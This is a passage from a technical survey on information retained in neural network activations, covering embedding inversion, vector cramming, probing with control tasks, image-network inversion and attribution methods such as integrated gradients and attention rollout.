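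SIPIT requires the model's weights and accurate activations at every position, which few attackers will have. Vec2text requires less. Elaasar and Lopes trained both parts of its decoder for text-embedding-3-small in about 62 hours on five GPUs.

In a test by Seputis and colleagues, vec2text recovered 36% of easy passwords, 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones from ada-002 embeddings. A different decoder recovered none from GTR-base embeddings. The passwords came from a real leak, and many were names or words followed by numbers, so they were less random than those a password manager generates.

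When Seputis and colleagues rounded GTR-base embeddings to 8 bits, search quality hardly changed, but the text became much harder to recover. In one collection, BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlapping word sequences, fell from 59.1 to 19.0. Adding random noise also made recovery harder, but too much noise damages search. Neither result guarantees protection, because the decoder had been trained on exact embeddings and, as Seputis and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker could train a new one on rounded embeddings. The same rounding left all the tested Llama and Qwen activations distinct, so this decoder's failure doesn't imply that different texts have become indistinguishable.

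### A vector optimised to hold text

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) searched for a vector that makes a language model reproduce a given text, whereas the experiments above use the vector that a model computes from the text. The researchers put one adjustable vector at the start of the input, where the first token's vector would normally be. They used gradient descent to adjust this vector until the model predicted the text, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Each text required its own search.

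The counting argument that gave about 3,900 tokens for a Llama-3.1-8B activation also sets a ceiling here. Llama-3.2-1B's vectors have 2,048 numbers of 16 bits, or 32,768 bits in total, and choosing one of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary takes log₂ 128,256, or about 16.97 bits. The vector can therefore specify at most

32,768 / 16.97 ≈ 1,931 tokens

This limit applies to sequences in which every token is equally likely. Ordinary text is partly predictable, so a decoder that models the language needs fewer bits per token and could in principle exceed the limit.

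The record of 1,568 tokens comes from the larger Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers and a ceiling of 3,862 tokens. The longest for Llama-3.2-1B was 512 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues counted a length as successful if the model predicted more than 99% of tokens correctly. The next length they tried was 2,048, so the limit under this criterion may be somewhat higher than 1,568.

To determine how much of this came from the vector, they measured the information gain, which is how much the vector lowers the sum of −log₂ p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. They also repeated the experiment with random word sequences, which are hard to predict from knowledge of English alone.

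| Measure | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for arbitrary tokens | 1,931 | 3,862 |
| Longest text from books | 512 | 1,568 |
| Longest sequence of random words | 316 | 792 |
| Information gain, books | 2,120 bits | 4,866 bits |
| Information gain, random words | 2,265 bits | 4,541 bits |

Llama-3.1-8B can reconstruct half as many tokens of random words as of book text from a vector, but the information gain from the vector is only 7% lower. The model can reconstruct more book text because it can predict part of it without the vector. The maximum length was the same for fan fiction published after the models' release as for the books, so the results don't depend on memorised text.

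Each Llama-3.1-8B vector has room for 65,536 bits, and an information gain of 4,866 bits is about 7% of that. Kuratov and colleagues measure capacity use in tokens instead. For books, they divide the 1,094 extra tokens that the model predicts correctly with the vector by the ceiling of 3,862 tokens, which gives 28%. But this assumes that every token takes 17 bits to encode, and a model that can partly predict real text needs far fewer bits per token.

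### What progressive cramming found

A model can meet the 99% criterion and still fail to reproduce the text on its own, because the test gives it the correct previous tokens at every step, even after a mistake. When the model has to generate the text without them, an early error changes everything that follows. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, repeated the experiment with 1,568 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B. The model predicted 99.96% of the tokens correctly when given the correct previous ones, but averaged only about 40% when it generated the text on its own.

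They solve this by building up the text gradually. They first optimise the vector until the model reproduces one token, then add the second token and continue from the same vector, and so on. They stop when the search can no longer reconstruct the text perfectly within a fixed number of steps. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gave an average of 1,438 tokens, all correct even when the model generated text freely. A variant that searches in fewer dimensions reached 1,697. Since a better search yields longer texts, these figures are lower bounds on how much text a vector can hold.

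They also depend on the model that reads the vector. When Tarasov and colleagues kept only the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B and briefly retrained the model, the average fell to 97 tokens. With four layers, it was 400. They conclude that capacity rises steadily with the number of layers, but in their own table SmolLM2-1.7B, a smaller model, held 455 tokens with its first eight layers and only 335 with all 24. The full model received no additional training, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

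A vector from which a model can perfectly reconstruct a text can still be of little use to the model. Tarasov and colleagues placed a crammed vector before the original text and tested the model on HellaSwag, where it chooses the most sensible of four continuations. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, where guessing would give 25%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test in which the model had to write its answers, accuracy fell almost to zero. A random vector did little harm, so the optimised vector caused the drop, not just the presence of an unfamiliar input.

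The damage occurs early in the model. When the researchers blocked attention to the vector in the first several layers, accuracy on HellaSwag returned to its original level, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. Blocking it in individual later layers had little effect on accuracy or reproduction, even though attention to the vector was strongest in those layers.

Tarasov and colleagues conclude that cramming steers the model towards certain words without giving it a representation it can use flexibly. This fits their method, since they searched only for a vector that would reproduce the text. But the original text was also present in the HellaSwag test, so the test measures interference and doesn't show whether the model could answer questions about a text from the vector alone.

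Cramming shows that a model can produce a long text from some vector, but it does not show that the model stores that much in its ordinary activations when it reads. Different searches for the same text led to nearly perpendicular vectors, so a crammed vector is only one of many possible codes for its text.

### What the decoder already knows

A decoder trained on language can fill in words that the vector doesn't specify. If an embedding reveals only that a text is a short question about the symptoms of asthma, a decoder that has seen many such questions may still write "What are the symptoms of asthma?" and match the original text exactly.

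Information gain separates the embedding's contribution from the decoder's. If the decoder gives this sentence a probability of 1/1,024 without the embedding and 1/2 with it, the embedding supplies 9 bits. This gain is the V-information for a single text, and it can be much smaller than the number of words suggests, even when an exact-match metric counts the reconstruction as a complete success.

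Kuratov and colleagues made this comparison for crammed vectors, but the vec2text studies did not make it for embeddings. Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that they can't separate the contribution of the embedding from the decoder's knowledge of language, and list several controls that would help:

| Control | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Give the decoder no embedding | How well it scores from knowledge of typical texts |
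| Give it the embedding of another text | How much comes from the general style of the texts |
| Look up the known text with the most similar embedding | Whether a search could replace the decoder |
| Recover only the set of words | Whether the difficulty lies in finding the words or ordering them |
| Generate many texts and choose the one with the closest embedding | Whether the trained decoder is needed |

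For the second control, the other text should come from the same category as the source. Otherwise, the decoder could do worse simply because it was given code instead of a health question. A more precise test would change one name or number in the source and check whether the reconstruction changes with it. This test is especially important for rare details, which a decoder is likely to replace with more common ones.

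These controls matter less for long exact matches. Llama-3.1-8B's average loss on the books in the cramming experiment was about 3 bits per token. At that rate, the chance of guessing a particular 32-token text without a vector would be 2⁻⁹⁶, or about 1 in 10²⁹, so knowledge of language alone cannot explain why vec2text recovered 92% of such texts. Knowledge of language could explain much more of a high similarity score. Elaasar and Lopes report BERTScores, which compare texts by the similarity of their tokens in context, above 87 out of 100 for all prose. Without the score for a mismatched embedding, it is impossible to tell how much of that similarity came from the embedding and how much from both texts being ordinary English.

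## Layer-by-layer measurements with probes

Researchers train a separate probe at each layer and compare the scores to find where in the network a piece of information became hard to read. A failed reconstruction doesn't show where this happened.

### What a probe's score measures

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model with two layers that combine each word with its context. They used sentences in which every word carries one of 45 tags, such as noun or adjective. The simplest probe receives the activation h of one word and computes a probability for each tag:

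p = softmax(Ah + b)

Here softmax converts 45 scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts A and b on about 40,000 sentences, while ELMo's weights stay fixed. On sentences not used in training, the probe for ELMo's first contextual layer chose the right tag for 97.2% of words.

Part of that score comes from the probe rather than from ELMo. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can recognise words from their activations can memorise a tag for each one, and a larger probe can memorise more.

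### Small probes and control tasks

To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang built a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag in every sentence, so "dog" might always be a verb. Grammar is no help in predicting these tags. The probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are the results for ELMo's first contextual layer:

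| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer with 1,000 units improved accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real tags and by 21.6 on the random ones. The larger probe also more often mislabeled names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it had combined separate cues into a category of its own. They recommend probes with both high selectivity and high accuracy, which are usually linear or very small.

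Small probes can miss information, though. In a second task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, such as the verb a subject belongs to. The simplest probe found 89.0% of these links, and a probe with one hidden layer found 92.3%. Hewitt and Liang conclude that simple probes cannot read some of ELMo's information about sentence structure. But the larger probe scored 93.0% on the random version of the task, so its extra accuracy is hard to interpret.

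A random network provides another baseline. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors but replaced the layers above them with untrained ones. These are the accuracies of the simplest probes:

| Activations | Parts of speech | Random tags | Grammatical links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 79.9% |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 89.7% |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 84.5% |

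The 96.6% accuracy on parts of speech is therefore almost no evidence that the second layer learned anything about grammar. The results for grammatical links are much stronger evidence, because randomly mixing the same word vectors does far worse.

Hewitt and Liang argue that the second layer may represent parts of speech better than the first, since its selectivity is higher (31.4 against 26.0). But the probe is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the activations, and a layer can gain selectivity just because individual words are harder to recognise in it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, which is a stronger claim than these results support. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar problem with a prompt-based probe. The probe scored about 94% on real tags and 74% on random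 ones, which made it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

Controls are most informative when they test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. The average margin for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.284 in AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

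### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train. If T is the property and R the activation, a probe q that assigns probabilities to the values of T has an average loss H_q(T | R), measured in bits. This loss can't be lower than the true remaining uncertainty H(T | R), so

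I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

A better probe brings the right-hand side closer to the true mutual information, so on this view it doesn't matter whether the probe has "learned the task itself". Pimentel and colleagues also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

Their baseline changes the input instead of the labels. They compare the activations of multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. For each estimate, they train 50 probes and keep the best. In English, the initial uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. The fastText vector reduces this to 0.39 bits and the BERT activation reduces it to 0.23, so BERT's gain from context is 0.16 bits.

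In six of the eleven languages, however, the estimated gain was negative. The true gain cannot be negative if each BERT activation is unique, because the activation then determines the word and therefore its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to limited training data. Even the best of 50 probes did not extract information that must have been present, so a strong probe's score is also a poor estimate of the total information present.

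Even a perfect probe trained on unlimited data would measure a fact about language and nothing about BERT, because activations that are unique to each sentence contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend studying how easily information can be extracted, which V-information was designed to measure.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two sides' controls, changing the labels and changing the representations, are equivalent if the change is random.

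The best probe depends on the claim being tested. A claim that a layer has lost information requires the strongest probe available, because a small one may fail to recover information stored in a complicated form. Success with a small probe is better evidence that the next layer could easily use the information, since a large probe may perform computations that the network never does.

### Inverting image networks

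Vision researchers first tried to locate information loss by turning activations back into images. Spiridonov and colleagues describe two such methods. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) used optimisation to search for an image that matches a layer's activations, while Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) trained a network to convert the activations into an image. In this work, shallow layers preserved photographic detail, and deeper layers preserved content that depended less and less on the image's details.

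These reconstructions show roughly where detail disappears, but Spiridonov and colleagues point out two weaknesses. A blurred reconstruction from the tenth layer reflects losses in all ten layers, so it doesn't show which layer caused the blur. The method can also fill in missing detail from its assumptions about natural images, much as a fluent text decoder fills in words. Researchers usually judged the pictures by eye, and only for a few networks.

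### The information bottleneck dispute

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) proposed a numerical alternative, describing each layer by its mutual information with the input and with the correct output. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) then tracked both quantities while training fully connected networks of at most seven layers on a simple yes-or-no task. They reported a short phase in which the layers gained information about the correct output, followed by a longer compression phase in which the layers lost information about the input.

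Saxe and colleagues (2018) repeated the analysis with other activation functions and found no compression phase in networks with ReLU. Gabrié and colleagues (2019) found that compression can occur with ReLU if the input contains both relevant and irrelevant information.

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers estimate mutual information. As long as a network sends different inputs to different activations, the true value never changes. One way to get a changing number is to sort activations into bins and treat all values in a bin as equal. Suppose a unit multiplies its input by a weight and applies either tanh, a function that levels off at 1, or ReLU. The two possible inputs are 0.2 and 0.4, and the bins are 0.1 wide:

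| Weight | tanh outputs | Bins | ReLU outputs | Bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 and 0.380 | Different | 0.2 and 0.4 | Different |
| 10 | 0.964 and 0.999 | Same | 2 and 4 | Different |

As training increases the weight, the estimate for tanh falls from one bit to zero, although the two outputs remain distinct. The estimate for ReLU stays at one bit. The bins and the activation function can therefore produce a compression phase even when no two inputs give the same output.

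Geiger's review (2022) found that the results depend heavily on the choice of estimator. Wickstrøm and colleagues (2023) later found both phases in VGG16, a larger image network. But at one layer their estimates violated the data processing inequality, which true mutual information always obeys, so at least one estimate must be wrong. The evidence doesn't support a general compression phase, and a falling estimate of mutual information doesn't establish that a network has lost part of its input.

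### What each layer loses of its own input

Spiridonov and colleagues measured how well a decoder can undo a single convolutional layer, rather than estimating mutual information. They studied nine networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At each layer, they trained the decoder on one patch from each of 40,000 images and tested it on one patch from each of 8,000 others.

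One of ResNet50's layers takes patches of 3 × 3 positions with 128 channels each, or 1,152 numbers, and turns each patch into 128 numbers. The main decoder is linear and reconstructs the 1,152 numbers from the 128. Its score is R², the share of the patches' variance that it recovers. Spiridonov and colleagues also tested wider decoders, which add a hidden layer with up to 16 times as many units as the probed layer has outputs.

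In seven of the nine networks, R² fell from near 1.0 in the first layer whose filters cover more than one position to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last such layer. In MobileNetV2, it fell only to 0.66. In EfficientNet-B0, it rose from 0.49 in the second-to-last of these layers to 0.79 in the last.

Depth is only part of the explanation. ResNet50 alternates between layers that reduce the number of channels and layers that expand it, and the expanding layers have an R² close to 1 at every depth. A layer's nominal compression, the ratio of its inputs to its outputs, can also overstate how much information the layer loses. If the four numbers in a patch are always equal, a layer can keep one of them and lose nothing, because the patches vary in only one direction.

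Spiridonov and colleagues therefore count the directions (principal components) that together account for 98% of the variance in a layer's input patches, and divide this count by the number of outputs. They call the result effective compression. Four layers in ResNet50 show why it matters. All of them turn 1,152 numbers into 128, a nominal compression of 9:

| Layer | Directions with 98% of variance | Effective compression | R² |
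|---|---|---|---|
| First | about 880 | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| Second | about 450 | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Third | about 870 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Fourth | about 970 | 7.6 | 0.38 |

The second layer's patches vary in about half as many directions, so 128 numbers can capture much more of their variation.

AlexNet has too few layers for this analysis. In the other eight networks, the Spearman correlation between effective compression and R² was between −0.55 and −0.91, where −1 would mean that a layer with higher effective compression always has a lower R². Nominal compression was a weaker predictor in all eight. Depth predicted R² better than effective compression did in VGG16 (−0.97) and GoogLeNet (−0.81, compared with −0.55 for effective compression), but it had no significant correlation with R² in ResNet50 or MobileNetV2.

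Part of this correlation follows from the decoder being linear. From 128 numbers, a linear decoder can only produce reconstructions that vary in 128 directions, so its R² can't exceed the share of variance in the 128 directions in which the input varies most. But the number of outputs explains only part of the loss. When the researchers trained a layer of the same size specifically to make its input recoverable, it scored higher than the original in nearly every case.

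### Pretrained and random weights

To see what training contributes, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced the weights of one layer at a time with random ones and fed the layer the same patches, both in the nine ImageNet networks and in four networks trained on smaller images. In 10 of the 13 networks, the input was slightly less recoverable on average with trained weights than with random ones. The average difference in R² ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a version of ResNet18.

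These averages obscure opposite effects in different layers of a network. In SqueezeNet, training raised R² by 0.167 in the layers that reduce the number of channels and lowered it by 0.130 in those with wider filters, for an average change of −0.006 over all layers.

Different properties of the trained weights also have opposite effects on R². A weight matrix can be split into the directions to which it responds and the strength of each response. Copying only the trained directions into a random layer raised R² in 11 of 13 networks. Copying only the strengths lowered it in all 13, as did making the random layer's outputs active as rarely as the trained layer's.

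The small differences are not reliable evidence about information, though. Spiridonov and colleagues separately tested encoders on tiny black-and-white patches, for which they could calculate the retained information exactly. They paired task-trained encoders with random ones. Ranking by linear R² put the encoder with more information first in only 67.8% of pairs, while ranking by the best possible decoder did so in 90.1%.

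In a subset of layers, Spiridonov and colleagues widened the decoder from 4 to 16 times the layer's width. This never changed R² by 0.01 or more when effective compression was below 1, but it did in 56% of the other cases, so many of the low scores would rise with a better decoder. The wide decoders also failed a memorisation check in which the researchers shuffled the patches to be reconstructed. The sign of the difference between trained and random weights was more stable, staying the same in 18 of 20 layers when they replaced the linear decoder with the widest one.

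### Why the layer scores don't multiply

Each R² measures how much a layer preserves of its own input, not of the original image. Multiplying the scores of successive layers does not give a meaningful estimate of the share of the image that survives.

Suppose an image consists of two independent numbers, x and y, with equal variance. The first layer outputs x and 0.1y, which loses nothing, and the second layer keeps only x. Half the image's variance is lost, but the second layer preserves 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99%, of the variance in its input, so the product of the two layers' scores is about 0.99. If the first layer had output x and 10y instead, the second layer would score only about 1%, even though half of the image would still be recoverable.

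The same effect may appear in networks trained on ten and on a hundred classes of small images. In the last layer of VGG16, R² was 0.98 for the ten-class version and 0.75 for the hundred-class version. With random weights in the probed layers, the average gap was almost the same, so the gap comes from the layers' inputs. A plausible explanation is that by this depth the ten-class network has reduced its images to a few directions, which leaves little information for the last layer to lose.

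A patch score can also exaggerate the loss within a layer. If the filters move one position at a time, each input position contributes to nine overlapping patches, and a ResNet50 layer with 128 input channels and 128 output channels produces about as many numbers as it receives. Information missing from one output may be available from its neighbours. ResNets also add each block's input to the output of its convolutions, so the next block may still receive information that a convolution lost.

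### Earlier words in language models

In a language model, the last token's activation must gather information about earlier words before it can lose any. Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, measured how well a decoder can recover those words from different layers. They trained a small adapter to convert the last token's activation, taken from 16-token Wikipedia passages, into input vectors for a second language model, which wrote out the passage. This decoder is much more powerful than a linear probe.

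In Llama-3.1-8B, Zhao and colleagues trained separate adapters for layers 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. Recovery was best around layers 10 to 15. Sentence structure was easiest to recover at layer 10, names and other entities at layer 15, and the topic remained about equally recoverable from layer 10 to layer 20. The best layer varied widely between models. The following scores are ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in words regardless of their order and would be 1 for a perfect reconstruction:

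| Model | Best layer | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 26 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B | 15 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 0.46 |

When Zhao and colleagues paired the activations with unrelated passages, the scores dropped sharply, so the decoder wasn't just writing typical Wikipedia sentences. It still invented details, though, and in one longer passage it changed the 37th Academy Awards to the 80th and 18 films to 14.

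Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between the activations of different prompts in Llama-3.1-8B grows with depth. This decoder's decline in performance after layer 15 of the same model therefore doesn't mean that prompts become indistinguishable.

Longer passages are harder to recover. At layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-1 fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token passages. In Llama-3.2-3B, it was 0.30 for both 128 and 256 tokens. Much of that score could come from common words, since any two long English texts share many of them.

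*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar limit. In Llama 3.2-1B, the estimated entropy of a layer's activations grew with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, after more tokens in deeper layers. The paper concludes that each layer has a fixed bandwidth and discards or distorts information beyond it. But the estimate comes from a trained autoencoder, so the plateau could also reflect the autoencoder's limits, as in the information bottleneck dispute.

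Using linear probes on Llama-2-7B, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) found that recovery of current and previous tokens declined steadily through the layers, while recovery of the next token improved. The decline was sharpest at the last token of a sentence's subject, which the paper interprets as a sign that the model combines several tokens into one unit. Studies differ on how easily a token's own identity can be recovered from the middle layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found it hardest there, whereas Wang, Ding and Zou (2025), in *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information*, found it easiest there in OPT-2.7b. The two studies used different models and scores, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

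A probe can also miss information because it reads the wrong part of the network. Mamba models carry information from earlier tokens forward in a recurrent state, separate from the residual stream. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) used a readout that ranks words on both the state and the residual stream. In a prompt that mentions the Space Needle, "Seattle" ranked first in the block 28 state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt, while its rank in the residual stream varied. In a question about emeralds, however, "May", the month whose birthstone is the emerald, became readable late in the residual stream but never reached the top 100 in the state.

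## Attribution from a representation to the inputs that shaped it

A readout that detects "Seattle" in an activation doesn't show which words of the prompt put it there. Attribution methods try to identify those words by dividing the value of an output, one entry in an activation, or a latent among the input tokens.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

In a linear model, each input contributes its coefficient times its value to the output, so in a + 10b the digits a = 3 and b = 4 contribute 3 and 40. Gradient times input extends this to neural networks by replacing the coefficient with the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as the input changes.

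The gradient measures only how the output responds to very small changes in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this limitation with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives x no credit, even though changing x from 2 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

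Their own method, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that represents the absence of information, such as a black image or a vector of zeros. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies this average by the distance:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0, the gradient of f is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. Multiplying the average gradient, ½, by the distance, 2, gives x a credit of 1. In real networks, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral.

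Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, which means that the credits add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus. Each small step along the line changes F by the sum, over all inputs, of the gradient's entry for that input times the step in that input, and these changes add up to the total change in F.

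### Dividing a product

Take F(x, y) = xy at x = 2 and y = 3, with both baselines at zero. The gradient with respect to x is y, so gradient times input credits x with 2 × 3 = 6. It also credits y with 6, so the total is 12, twice the output. With integrated gradients, the gradient with respect to x grows from 0 to 3 along the straight line from the baseline to the input, averaging 1.5. So x gets 2 × 1.5 = 3, and y also gets 3.

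The inputs 1 and 6 also receive credits of 3 and 3, as does every other pair with a product of 6. For this function and baseline, each credit is always half the output, so the credits provide no information about the inputs beyond what the output provides. Contribution shares can therefore satisfy completeness exactly without determining the inputs.

The credits also depend on the baseline and on the path from the baseline to the input:

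| Method | Credit for x | Credit for y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| From (0, 0), raising x first, then y | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, but both (0, 0) and (0, 1) give an output of exactly zero. They justify the straight line by proving that it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to inputs that play the same role and have the same values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews several such proofs and notes that each fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

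The Shapley method instead averages the credits over several paths, one for each order in which the inputs can be changed one at a time from their baseline to their actual values. For the product, it also gives each input a credit of 3. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x, y), at x = 1 and y = 3, integrated gradients give x all the credit, whereas the Shapley method gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

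Even the 6 and 6 from gradient times input correctly measure how much the output falls when either x or y is set to zero. These two effects don't add up to the output because each input matters only if the other is nonzero.

### Attention weights and rollout

Beyond the first layer of a language model, an attention weight connects two activations that already mix information from several input words. A large weight on the position of "dog" may therefore bring in information about the words around it, so attention weights can't simply be read as each word's share of a representation, even though they are never negative and add up to one.

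Different attention weights can also produce the same output. Suppose a head attends to three positions whose values are the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an average of 1, and so do 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that such alternatives generally exist when a text has at least two more tokens than the head's value vectors have entries. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so alternatives generally exist for texts of 66 or more tokens.

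Anyone with access to the model can still read the attention weights it computed in a given run, but the proof shows that part of those weights may have no influence on the head's output. When Brunner and colleagues removed that part, the apparent strong attention to the marker between sentences in BERT's middle layers disappeared.

Attention rollout tries to trace the weights back to the original tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the weights of all the heads in a layer into a matrix W. A position also keeps its own previous activation through the residual stream, so they give half the weight to that (I is the identity matrix) and multiply the results for all L layers:

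A = 0.5W + 0.5I

R = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁

Suppose a text has two tokens and a small model has two layers with the same attention weights. The first position attends 60% to itself and 40% to the second, while the second attends 80% to itself and 20% to the first. The rows of A are then (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). After two layers, the share of the first position attributed to its own token is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66, and the remaining 0.34 is attributed to the second token. A related method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from each token to the position.

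Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow on a six-layer model trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" token and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then ranked the tokens by this effect and by each attention measure. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation with the token-replacement ranking at the last layer was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

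The improvement did not appear in DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT that Abnar and Zuidema tested on film reviews. All three correlations with input gradients were between 0.09 and 0.14 at the last layer. The test covered only 100 reviews, and gradients are a weaker reference than replacing tokens, but these correlations are too low to support rollout as a general method.

Rollout also has a problem in models that write from left to right, where early tokens accumulate weight simply because more positions can attend to them. Abnar and Zuidema warned about this and suggested a correction. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model and compared it with its own method, which suppresses attention to one token at a time and measures the effect on the output. On a question-answering dataset, rollout reached an average precision of 23.1 and the suppression method reached 73.7. The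 comparison may favor *AtMan*'s own method, but the gap is large.

Attention rollout ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. A token with an attention weight of 0.9 contributes nothing if its value vector is zero. Two contributions can also cancel out, which rollout cannot represent because attention weights are never negative. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention could spread information, not of how the activations actually evolve.

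### How much of its own token an activation keeps

Brunner and colleagues used gradients to measure mixing more directly. They passed 408 short texts, totaling 21,723 tokens, through the 12-layer version of BERT, a 2018 model that processes text in both directions. For each activation, they computed how much it changes when each input token's vector changes slightly. A token's share is the size of this change divided by the sum of the sizes of the changes for all tokens.

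| Layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has the largest share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

Brunner and colleagues place the start of strong mixing at the third layer, after which some positions respond most to a token other than their own. But after a single layer, the median contribution of a position's own token is already less than a third of the total. Most of the rest comes from nearby words, and distant words gain influence in the later layers.

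They also tested whether the activation still identifies its token. They trained a linear map from activations back to input vectors, then picked the token in the same text whose vector was closest to the map's output. At the last layer, this picked the right token 93% of the time. Another token contributed most to the activation at 30% of positions. Since the decoder failed at only about 7% of positions, it recovered the right token despite another token's larger contribution at roughly 23% of positions or more.

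In the same way, a decoder can recover the digit a from a + 10b despite a's small gradient share. Gradient share measures sensitivity, and even a small response can be enough to identify a token if the response has a direction of its own.

The 93% is less impressive than it sounds because the decoder only had to choose among the tokens of one text, 58 on average, rather than BERT's whole vocabulary. Each input vector also includes information about the token's position, which could help the decoder. Brunner and colleagues cite evidence that BERT discards much of its position information after the third layer, so position probably doesn't explain the whole result.

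Newer studies use other methods instead of measuring these shares. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) looked up the vocabulary token closest to each activation and found that from about the eighth layer, the activation no longer resembled its own token. Brunner and colleagues saw a similar decline in BERT from the fourth layer when they skipped the linear map, but they recovered most of the tokens when they used it. The decline may therefore reflect a change in how the model encodes the token. *TIDE* (2026) nevertheless treats weak token identity as a design flaw. Llama-style models supply the token's vector only once, before the first layer, and *TIDE* proposes making it available to every layer.

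In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) found that activations at unremarkable tokens, such as commas and articles, carry a surprising amount of context from elsewhere in the text. Removing these tokens from the prompt lowered language models' scores on a general knowledge test and a test with long texts. This fits the idea that models collect information at these positions, but removing the tokens also makes the text ungrammatical, which could itself lower the scores.

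A source's influence can also move to another position. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) changed activations in several language models on prompts that mention a starting month. Changes at the month's position had the most effect in the early layers, while changes at the last position had the most effect in roughly the last third of the layers. An attribution that is correct for the month's position in a late layer could therefore miss the influence that has moved to the last position.

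### Attribution graphs

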